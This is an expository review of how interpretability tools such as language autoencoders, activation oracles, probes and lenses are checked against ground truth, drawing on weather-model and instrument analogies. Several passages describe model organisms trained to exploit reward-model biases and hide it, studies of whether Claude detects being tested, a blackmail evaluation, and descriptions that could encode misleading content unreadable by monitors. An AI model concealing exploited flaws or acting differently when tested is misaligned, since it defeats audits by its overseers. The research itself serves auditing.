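The descriptions also contain claims about the text the model has just read, which readers can check against that text. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. The rest were false or unsupported. A typical mistake was to say that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle when it did not.

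Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. This advice is sensible, but they could test it only on claims about the text. People use these tools mainly for claims about what the model believes or plans. Those claims can't be checked in the same way, and nobody knows whether they are wrong more or less often than claims about the text.

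The systems that Anthropic released for four smaller open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that between 76% and 93% of these systems' assertions were contradicted or unsupported by the text. For example, one passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a single description from the verbalizer contained three different names, all wrong.

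Yet the same descriptions carried a lot of information. Another language model, given only a description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In the Grizzell case, the description was right that the passage concerned somebody's real name.

More training may not make the descriptions more truthful, even if it improves the rebuilding. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as the rebuilding improved. Anthropic had earlier found that the rate of false claims in its own systems stayed roughly constant.

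### A good fit to a false description

Atmospheric scientists also check an estimated state by running it through the forward model to see whether it reproduces the signal. An estimate can pass this test and still be wrong, because several states can produce the same signal, as the two-layer example of optimal estimation showed.

An additional problem with a natural language autoencoder is that the reconstructor learns its forward model from the verbalizer's own descriptions, whereas physics determines a sodar's before anyone estimates the wind. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "mouse" for a rabbit and "rabbit" for a mouse. The reconstructor would learn the reversed meanings and rebuild every activation just as well, but the descriptions would mislead people each time.

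*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that any consistent relabelling of the descriptions leaves the rebuilding score unchanged, provided the reconstructor reverses the relabelling. No score, however high, therefore guarantees that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions.

Anthropic's systems don't seem to rely much on a private code of this kind. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But that mainly rules out messages hidden in the exact wording. A false claim in plain English keeps its meaning when paraphrased and may still help rebuild the activation.

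*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it truthfully. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong, just as "the tall woman in the navy coat" may pick out the right person in a crowd even if her coat is black.

A test on the small model Qwen2.5-7B showed how weakly the rebuilding error can depend on whether the descriptions are true. The researchers trained one system in the ordinary way. For another, they told Claude to write false initial descriptions, such as one claiming that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Both systems were then trained in the same way to reduce the rebuilding error.

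| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims before this training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, the system with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one. The reconstruction scores alone therefore gave little reason to prefer either system.

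One likely explanation is that a few true words supply most of the information the reconstructor needs. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and the end strongly affects the activation at the last token. In a quick side experiment, a system that started from only the final paragraph of each normal description, the part about the last token, still explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also have carried information, because they tended to stay near the subject of the text and the reconstructor could have learned which falsehoods went with which subjects.

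Training did remove useless text. In another version, every initial description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence was always the same, so it couldn't help distinguish one activation from another, and it disappeared within 100 training steps. Training to rebuild activations can therefore remove false statements that carry no information, but it puts little pressure on false statements that carry some.

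This was a small test on one fairly old model, with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for it. Claude judged the claims by comparing them with the text, which doesn't settle whether they described the model's internal computation. The ordinary system made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6, so the effect may differ in size in large models. But one example is enough to show that a system can get a high score while its descriptions are almost entirely false.

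### Could the verbalizer answer without the activation?

Some verbalizers answer questions instead of writing open-ended descriptions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training combined questions with known answers and tasks such as predicting the words near an activation. In one demonstration, a model had learned to help users guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

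It can be hard to tell where such answers come from. An oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. This is called *text inversion*, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to it. The paper also reports that the oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed.

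*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier verbalizer of this type with a control. The benchmark asked for facts such as a country's currency. The verbalizer received activations from a model that had read the country's name, while the control received the name and no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64%. On Ministral 8B, the verbalizer scored 61% and the control 68%.

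A model with the same general knowledge can pass the benchmark without the activations, so we can't tell from equal scores whether the verbalizer learned anything from them beyond the input text. The verbalizer may still have used the activations.

Li and colleagues trained a model on invented facts about invented people, so that verbalizers couldn't answer from general knowledge. Verbalizers that had not learned these facts got none of them right, and training a verbalizer on similar facts didn't help. A linear probe on the activations averaged 25%, against 10% for guessing, so the activations contained at least some of the information. However, the probe had labelled examples of the answers, which the verbalizers lacked.

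Denamganaï ran a related test on natural language autoencoders, which Li and colleagues did not test. A language model read a description of an activation, then tried to distinguish a true account of the conversation from versions with one or two false details. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled descriptions and 100 is a perfect ranking, it scored 12 with descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25 with descriptions of Gemma 3 12B's. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100.

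The conversation is a better source for such facts, so a verbalizer is most valuable when the text doesn't contain the answer. Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and found the correct label by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activations, but the hint never appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions.

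### Finding a planted fault

The best reply to these criticisms comes from audits, in which an investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model. The investigator can use a description as a lead and then check it, so the tool may be valuable even if many of the claims it produces are false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a fault. The researchers had trained it on fabricated documents about an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model internally identified its odd habits as matching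 documented flaws in the scoring.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without searching the training data, something the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it and found descriptions that mentioned known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features from a learned list, did not reliably help.

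The verbalizer may not have read all of this from the activations, because it began as a copy of the faulty model and its weights already contained the fake Oxford study. An auditor may not care where the information came from, since knowledge in the copy is also evidence about the original, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation represented.

Some evidence suggests that the activations did contribute. A system trained on a later layer did not produce the reward-model terms, although it often mentioned individual biases. If the verbalizer had relied only on its own memory, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

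In this audit, the tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. When agents could search only the early training data, which included the fake documents, they found the cause quickly by searching, and the tool's descriptions didn't help further.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, a fault that nobody had planted. In one example, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. This confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions.

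Success in such audits may not carry over to everyday behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected model behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested whether an AI agent could predict if a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Agents given activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders predicted no better than an agent that saw only the transcript. These tools may do better in audits because training a model narrowly on a planted fault changes its activations in ways that are unusually easy to notice.

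The type of question probably matters too. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed its inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In cases like this, the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when a change affected the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The agent had to guess the cause from words that appeared together, whereas the researchers had established it by changing the prompt and rerunning the model.

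## What could serve as ground truth for a model's internal state?

Engineers can check a sodar against sensors in the air, carried by a mast or a balloon, although the balloon's readings need correcting. Researchers can't measure a model's beliefs directly, so they check probes, lenses and verbalizers against substitutes. Some use facts about the world. Others create a known state in the model, change the input in ways that should change the state, or define an activation's meaning from the network's mathematics.

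### Facts about the world

Researchers usually test truth probes against labels that record what is true in the world, so a probe scores worse for correctly reading a model's mistake, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a model is mistaken about 20 of 100 statements, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 80%, while a program that ignored the model and looked everything up in an encyclopedia would score 100%.

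Researchers can tell the belief reader from the encyclopedia only by the 20 mistakes, and to find those mistakes they need to know what the model believes. They can infer its beliefs from its answers, but this assumes that the model answers sincerely, and people mostly want a probe for cases where it might not.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate two things that "ground truth" can mean when researchers test explanations of a model's predictions. It can mean the features that really determine the label, or the features that the model used, even if these were spurious clues. They measure what the model used by intervening. If f(x) is the model's score for an input x, then

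importance of part S = f(x) − f(x without S).

Removing part of a photograph leaves a hole or a patch unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the score. The study therefore uses artificial data, building on an earlier set of computer-generated birds whose wings or beaks can be left out cleanly.

This provides a reference for which inputs matter, but not for what the model represents. It can also mislead about the inputs when one can substitute for another, as neurons A and B did in the earlier example. If either the wing or the beak is enough to identify the species, the formula gives both an importance of zero.

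### Cyclones and coastlines inside weather models

AI weather models are a good test case because people can measure the atmosphere they represent. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, studied GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations in a middle layer into 4,096 features, of which at most 32 are active at any one point on the model's map. They tested how well each feature alone could predict where tropical cyclones were, using crowdsourced storm outlines as labels.

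The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, and the best single neuron scored 0.01. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect detector scores 1. Points outside cyclones outnumber points inside them by about 10,000 to 1, so 0.48 is better than it sounds. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because MacMillan and Ouellette counted every point only partly inside a storm as outside it when they transferred the outlines to GraphCast's internal grid.

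Even a perfect match with the labels would not show what the feature represents. As MacMillan and Ouellette point out, a feature that is active around hurricanes might only respond to strongly rotating air at certain latitudes. They therefore raised or lowered the feature by up to 50% at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Raising it strengthened the predicted storm and lowering it weakened the storm, while the path stayed roughly the same. The largest increase produced a runaway, physically impossible storm. With moderate changes, the wind and pressure around the eye still balanced each other as they do in real hurricanes, although later layers may have corrected some of the disruption. The evidence that GraphCast *uses* the feature comes from this intervention, since the storm outlines only helped identify which feature to test.

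Two GraphCast features rise and fall through the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among the model's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other data, but they say they have shown only a correlation. Sunlight and temperature near the poles also follow the seasons, so a feature for either of them could track the ice fairly well. Features from a copy of GraphCast with random weights also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather has them, but those features looked much less like weather patterns.

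Some features of the trained model followed the layout of GraphCast's internal grid rather than the weather, so no label that describes the atmosphere could have identified them.

Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained linear probes on activations from the encoder of Aurora, a Microsoft weather model. The encoder processes the weather data before forecasting begins. One probe distinguished land from sea with 99.89% accuracy. But a map of land and sea is one of the encoder's inputs, so the result shows that the encoder preserves the map and does not show that Aurora can infer where the coasts are. Temperature is also an input, and Richards and Balan calculated their third target, atmospheric instability, from temperature and humidity, which are both inputs.

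The probe for extreme heat detected 95.1% of the points above the 75th percentile of temperature but only 79.5% of those above the 99th. Its overall accuracy at the 99th-percentile threshold was still 99.0%. However, the published figures imply that only about 3% of points were that hot, so a probe that never reported extreme heat would have been about 97% accurate. Richards and Balan think the probe missed cases because the model represents rare events poorly. The probe could equally be at fault, since it had data from less than three days in July 2024, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

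They also conclude that "the model" relies heavily on the difference between land and sea, because the strength of the land-sea direction in the activations has a 98% correlation with the predicted probability of land. But both numbers come from the probe, which calculates the probability by passing the strength of that direction through a curve. The correlation therefore isn't evidence of how Aurora makes its forecasts.

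### Programs, secrets and habits planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid the gap between the world and the model by choosing what the model contains. In the strictest version, they write a short program, such as one that counts how often each letter appears in a word, and compile it into a transformer's weights. They then know where in the network each step of the program happens. A method that can't recover the program has clearly failed. Recovering it is weaker evidence that the method will work on trained models, because training tends to produce much messier networks than a compiler does.

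Researchers lose some of this certainty when they make the network more natural. If they train a network on the letter-counting task in the ordinary way, they no longer know which algorithm it has learned. They can adjust the training to force it to use a chosen algorithm, but the adjustment may introduce features that ordinary training would not.

Researchers usually plant a fact, a preference or a hidden goal in a large model through extra training. They call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The models described earlier that kept a secret word or exploited 47 supposed biases in their own scoring are examples. The researchers know what they trained the model on and can measure how often it shows the planted behaviour, but they do not know how the model stores what it learned. If a model keeps recommending lasagne, the label "prefers Italian food"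 fits whether it has something like a preference for Italian food or merely a habit of producing certain words after questions about dinner.

Experiments support the earlier suspicion that planted states are unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, each trained on a narrow subject, and compared their activations on unrelated text with those of the same models before that training. An AI agent could usually work out the subject of the extra training from the difference. These traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training.

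In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small open models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a liking for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Some models learned from example conversations or invented documents. Others learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the most realistic version, the researchers mixed these pairs into the original training data and reran that stage of the training.

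The team then tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and observing how the output changes. The results varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only 11% in models made by the most realistic method. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the team tested this only on the cake-baking quirk, which was hard to identify anyway.

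Szablewski and colleagues also trained student models on the outputs of the quirky ones. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but the oracles identified it in only 16% of cases, and in about 6% when the teacher had been trained on pairs of answers. One possible reason is that the students were trained on ordinary-looking replies, never on the odd documents or dialogues used to plant the quirk in the teacher.

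*Narrow Finetuning* recommended mixing in unrelated data to make planted states more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues tested equal amounts of quirky and unrelated data in eight comparisons using activation oracles. The mixture made the quirk clearly harder to find in two comparisons, easier in two and about as hard in four. Their best results generally depended on comparing the model with its original version, but there may be no suitable original for a fault that arises during a company's normal training.

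Planting a state can also make it harder to read, because the training can damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe pairs of models that show a planted behaviour equally often, but one model in each pair has partly lost the ability to hold a conversation. They repeated some of the tests on 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A tool's score on planted states could therefore be too high because the training left an obvious trace, or too low because it damaged the model's other abilities.

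Their remedy is to mix the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(planted).

The value of q ranges from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the model with the behaviour fully planted. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour but does less damage. This assumes that a model is more natural the closer it is to the original, which is sensible for a small quirk. But a hidden goal acquired during normal training might change many other things about a model, in which case a model organism kept close to the original would be unrealistic in a new way.

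Nobody yet knows how closely planted states resemble natural ones, because the comparison requires natural states whose content researchers already know. Researchers occasionally find such a state by tracing a fault to its cause, as Anthropic did when it connected Claude's unexpected Russian replies to badly translated training examples. These cases involve no artificial planting, but they are too rare to serve as a general reference.

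### Nine sentences, one of them altered

Researchers can add a vector to a model's activations while it reads, instead of retraining it. They know exactly what they added and where. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues used this method in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026) to compare what a probe can recover with what the model can report.

They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers have published versions from every stage of training, a list of nine short sentences such as "The cat sleeps on the couch." The prompt warned that one or more sentences might be altered in the model's internal processing, though not in their words. At every token of one sentence, the researchers changed the activation h to

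h + α · r · v.

Here v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of an activation in that layer, and α sets the strength. In half the trials the direction was random, and in the other half it represented the concept of a particular word. At the end of the prompt, the model had to identify the altered sentence by its number. A linear probe made the same choice from the model's activation at the last token. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

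With α at 4 and the vector added in the first layer, the results were:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, then, a probe could easily read the location from the activations, although the model's answers were no better than guesses. The information was present but not reported. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from 288 labelled trials and the model received none.

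The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. Rubin and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which the released model answered best. When they added the vector in layer 6 instead, the model was right only 37.7% of the time.

The probe could even recover the location from an untrained network, where it was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In a separate experiment with three random networks, the researchers left out the warning and the question and doubled the strength of the added vector. A probe placed just after the list was right 31.5% of the time, and 256 tokens further on it was right 21.5% of the time. Without an added vector, it was right about 11% of the time.

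Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones even in a model with random weights, so a large disturbance leaves a trace without any training. A trained model that names the right sentence may be detecting this trace, which would not require a general ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues have neither ruled out introspection nor shown that the model uses the same information as the probe.

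The experimenter knows exactly where a vector was injected, but it is much less clear what state, if any, the injection puts the model in. A vector four times as long as a normal activation is a very large change, and a random direction may not correspond to anything the model represents. A method that locates such a vector could easily miss a belief that changes the activations only slightly. The probes were also sensitive to changes in the list's text and numbering, so they might not work even on somewhat different lists.

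### Does the reading move when it should?

Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoders on real evaluations, in which nobody had planted the state of interest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for whether Claude Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested. They therefore changed things that should strengthen or weaken this belief and checked whether the tool's readings moved in the same direction.

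For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses and had the tool describe the activation at each one. An AI grader flagged the transcript if any description indicated that Claude thought it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the tool had apparently detected that topic rather than a belief that Claude was being tested.

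Next they steered Claude using the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a neutral prompt. Adding this difference to Claude's activations raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.

Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

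These results show that the readings are sensitive to changes that probably affect the belief, but not how strong the belief is. Someone who carried an unmarked thermometer from a cold room to a warm one would see the column rise, but couldn't read the temperature of either room from it. If Claude's confidence that it was being tested rose from 20% to 60%, a tool whose readings went from 2% to 6% would pass the test as well as one that went from 20% to 60%.

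The absolute numbers are even harder to interpret because a transcript is flagged if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description independently had a 1% chance of mentioning one, the chance of a flag would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. For the same model, it would be 10% with 10 descriptions and 87% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary and advise using the readings only to compare conditions.

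Claude's own words provided a partial check on one evaluation, a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. Claude voiced suspicion more often than the tool detected it. The 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a response thousands of tokens long and could easily miss the relevant passage. But the descriptions did not mention suspicion even at tokens right next to where Claude voiced it.

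### Test-like or just formatted like a test?

A reading can also move in the expected direction for the wrong reason. When Claude made the chemistry question more realistic, it also removed the lettered options and the exam style, so a tool that responded only to format would have given lower readings as well.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's format from its purpose in an experiment with probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the standard probe on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in both format and purpose, then tested it on user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions and on conversational text from a dataset meant for testing. A second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

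| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test item | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user request | 0% | 0% |
| User request in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to recognise benchmark formatting. Rewriting the user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was not responding to formality.

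Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference in purpose. This is less certain, because all the conversational test items were opening lines from a single collection of dialogues. An opening line gives little sign that it belongs to a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection instead. A better check would use conversational tests from a source outside the probe's training data.

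The steering test has a related weakness because it relies on a direction that researchers built from particular prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs that all framed the same tasks. If the resulting directions represented a model's sense of being tested, the wording should not have mattered much.

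Most of each direction came from the wording used to build it. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions built from different wordings still had something in common, but their average cosine was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël then used the directions to test whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Averaging over many wordings would help, while testing on more prompts would make little difference. Four models are too few to establish how awareness changes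 with size, but they are enough to show that a single wording can't give a reliable answer.

This makes the steering result harder to interpret, although it doesn't mean that models lack a representation of being tested, and Noël did not test natural language autoencoders. The added vector may have contained something specific to the prompt that announced a test, and the tool may have described that. Repeating the experiment with vectors from several wordings would help to distinguish this from a representation of being tested. It would also help to check that the readings stay the same after changes that shouldn't affect the belief, such as turning a genuine user's request into a multiple-choice question.

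### A definition from the model's own geometry

The proposals so far all rely on evidence from outside the network's own mathematics. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) argue that the network itself determines what each activation means. Their *Geometric Lens* maps an activation to the word that the remaining layers would turn it into if no other token interfered.

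The idea starts from the model's last step, which gives each word j in the vocabulary the score

Wⱼ · z + bⱼ,

where z is the final vector and Wⱼ and bⱼ are fixed after training. Every possible z has a highest-scoring word, so the space of final vectors divides into regions, one for each word that can win. Ma and Wolfinger show that these regions form a *Laguerre–Voronoi diagram*. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, each point belongs to the nearest of several centres, as each house in a town might belong to the nearest school. In the Laguerre version, each centre cⱼ also has a weight νⱼ that enlarges or shrinks its region, and a point belongs to the centre with the smallest value of

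|z − cⱼ|² − νⱼ.

If cⱼ = Wⱼ/2 and νⱼ = bⱼ + |Wⱼ|²/4, then |z − cⱼ|² − νⱼ expands to |z|² − (Wⱼ · z + bⱼ). Since |z|² is the same for every word, the word with the highest score, Wⱼ · z + bⱼ, has the smallest value of this expression.

One could label an activation from an earlier layer by running it through the rest of the network and seeing which region it ends up in, but attention would add information from other tokens along the way. The Geometric Lens prevents this by making the token attend only to itself from that layer onwards. The reading is the word that the network then scores highest. Like the logit lens, this method needs no sample of text.

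The main theorem behind the lens covers only a model with a single input token and activation functions made of straight-line pieces. Most current models use smooth curves, which Ma and Wolfinger approximate with straight pieces. The theorem's formulas also omit the rescaling of vectors between layers. The lens runs the real network with only the attention changed, so these simplifications affect the geometric explanation more than the readings.

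A more basic problem is that any network will produce *some* top word for any activation. The lens's answer depends on Ma and Wolfinger's decision to remove the context, and other choices would also give definite answers. For example, they could have switched off the token's attention to itself as well, or estimated the effect of an average context, as the Jacobian lens does. The lens also shows only what would happen at the token's own position. In "The capital of France is", the model may store information at "France" mainly for later tokens to use, and a reading at "France" could miss it. A network in which no token attends to any other is also very different from the network in ordinary use.

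Ma and Wolfinger's evidence is indirect. They gave four models a distracting sentence, for example that Marseille and Lyon had swapped names in a fictional world, and then asked which city the Louvre is in. The models usually named one of the distracting cities, but the Geometric Lens often gave the right city when applied to the activations at layer 20. It did at least as well as the logit lens and another method, Patchscopes, in all twelve combinations of model and city. For questions about Berlin on the small model Phi-2, it was right 49% of the time, while Patchscopes was right 13% of the time and the logit lens was never right. But for questions about London on Gemma-2-9B, the Geometric Lens was right only 6% of the time.

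The test favours the Geometric Lens somewhat, because Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 after seeing that this lens tended to give correct facts around that layer. The test also has the same problem as world labels, because a lens scores well if it produces "Paris" for a question about the Louvre, whether or not the model represented Paris at that layer.

The lens's proponents acknowledge that confirming any ground truth of this kind is circular. To check the lens's readings, researchers would need to know the right ones already, or at least have two independent ways of finding them and compare the results. Chang described much the same circularity for thermometers. A planted state could provide one of these independent ways: researchers could add a known concept to an activation and see whether the lens identifies it. Ma and Wolfinger have not reported such a test, and they leave for later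 the question of whether changing an activation's region changes what the model does.

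## Which checks carry over from instruments to models, and where does the comparison break?

Researchers who have no reference value for a model's state can still test whether their method detects anything in the setting where they use it. They can compare its reading on a *positive control*, a case where they know the state is present, with a *null*, the range of readings it gives for random input. If the positive control scores no higher than the null, a low reading in that setting doesn't show that the state is absent.

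*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used such checks to re-examine a research program on how language models refuse harmful requests. It describes six failures, most of which first looked like findings because the faulty measurement produced a plausible number.

### A positive control that looked random

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction for refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies in the part of the activation space that represents moral content. Three directions, each a difference between average activations, described that part. Any other direction's score is the share of its length that lies within the space those three span, from 0 (at right angles to it) to 1 (entirely inside it). The measurement used a token just before the model's reply, where its decision to refuse can be read.

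As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions and measured them the same way. They scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same spread as the model's activations. A low score for refusal therefore couldn't show that refusal lay outside the moral space, because directions known to be moral scored low too.

The cause was that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the *participation ratio*,

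PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If ten directions vary equally, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has 90% of the variance and the others share the rest, it is about 1.2. At the decision token it was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at tokens in the request itself.

In a space of n equally used dimensions, a random direction typically has about √(3/n) of its length inside a given three-dimensional subspace. With 4,096 dimensions, that fraction is 0.03, so a score of 0.45 would be far above chance. With 14.7 dimensions, the fraction is itself 0.45, the same as the positive control's score. Reblitz-Richardson writes that the moral directions scored below random ones, but the figures show only that they scored below the 95th percentile of random ones, so it is safer to say that the method couldn't distinguish the two.

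A sodar that receives no echo can't show that the air is calm either, but its software can usually detect that the echo is weak. The measurement on the model returned an ordinary-looking number, and only the control revealed the problem.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing individual directions at such tokens instead. On OLMo, the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement was at most about 0.10, against a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random pairs. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model actively separating the two. That seems too strong, since nearly three in ten random pairs would have a cosine that small in a space of 15 equally used dimensions.

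### Other plausible numbers

The null can also fail when a single entry in the activation vector is far larger than the rest, as happens in some models. In Qwen2.5-7B, one entry accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all random directions drawn to match the activations pointed along it. The 95th percentile of the null rose to 0.92, leaving almost no room for a real effect to exceed it. Dividing each entry by its own typical spread usually fixes this, but in one test it gave the opposite answer from removing the outlying entries. Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the token or the prompt format in such cases, because no choice of null will help.

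An outlier can distort measurements at some tokens and barely affect others. One entry in Llama-3.1-8B has 32% of the variance, which could have cast doubt on all the results for that model. But the fault affected other tokens, and correcting for outliers barely changed the null at the decision token, from 0.148 to 0.114.

Another check measured how much each part of OLMo contributes to the refusal direction. The contributions should add up to 1, but they added up to 3.05. The result still passed because the check only required a total of at least 0.90. OLMo rescales the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, and the calculation had left out this step. Including it brought the total to 0.9999. Llama and Qwen do not rescale at that point, so the same code did not produce this error on them.

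On gpt-oss-20b, the failure came from a ceiling effect, because the model was already firmly refusing the harmful requests. This made it look as if reasoning could push the model only towards refusal. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. Openings that made a harmless request look suspicious led to refusal in 7 of 7 cases, while openings that excused a harmful request led to compliance in 0 of 7. The standard method for estimating uncertainty gave an error range of zero, because every resample of seven failures is also seven failures, but a true compliance rate of about 35% would still produce none in seven 5% of the time. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a series of openings from weak to strong, the strong ones made the model comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when repeated.

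The last failure came from measuring too late in the network. At layer 16, adding harmful content to Llama's activations affected refusal much more than removing it did, which gave an asymmetry score of +0.82. OLMo scored −0.20. This suggested that refusal, once triggered, is hard to reverse in Llama but not in OLMo. But removing harmful content did have a consistent effect on Llama at layers 8 to 14, so refusal was apparently already determined by layer 16. At layer 12, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo scored −0.54, which reduced the gap from 1.03 to 0.26.

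### Four rules from one research program

Reblitz-Richardson reduces the lessons to four rules:

1. Compare every reading with both a null and a positive control, measured in the same place.
2. When an intervention gives chaotic results, check a different outcome that it should also change.
3. Before an experiment, calculate whether any affordable sample could detect the effect.
4. When claiming that a decision draws on some information, state the layer and whether the model had already settled on the decision by then.

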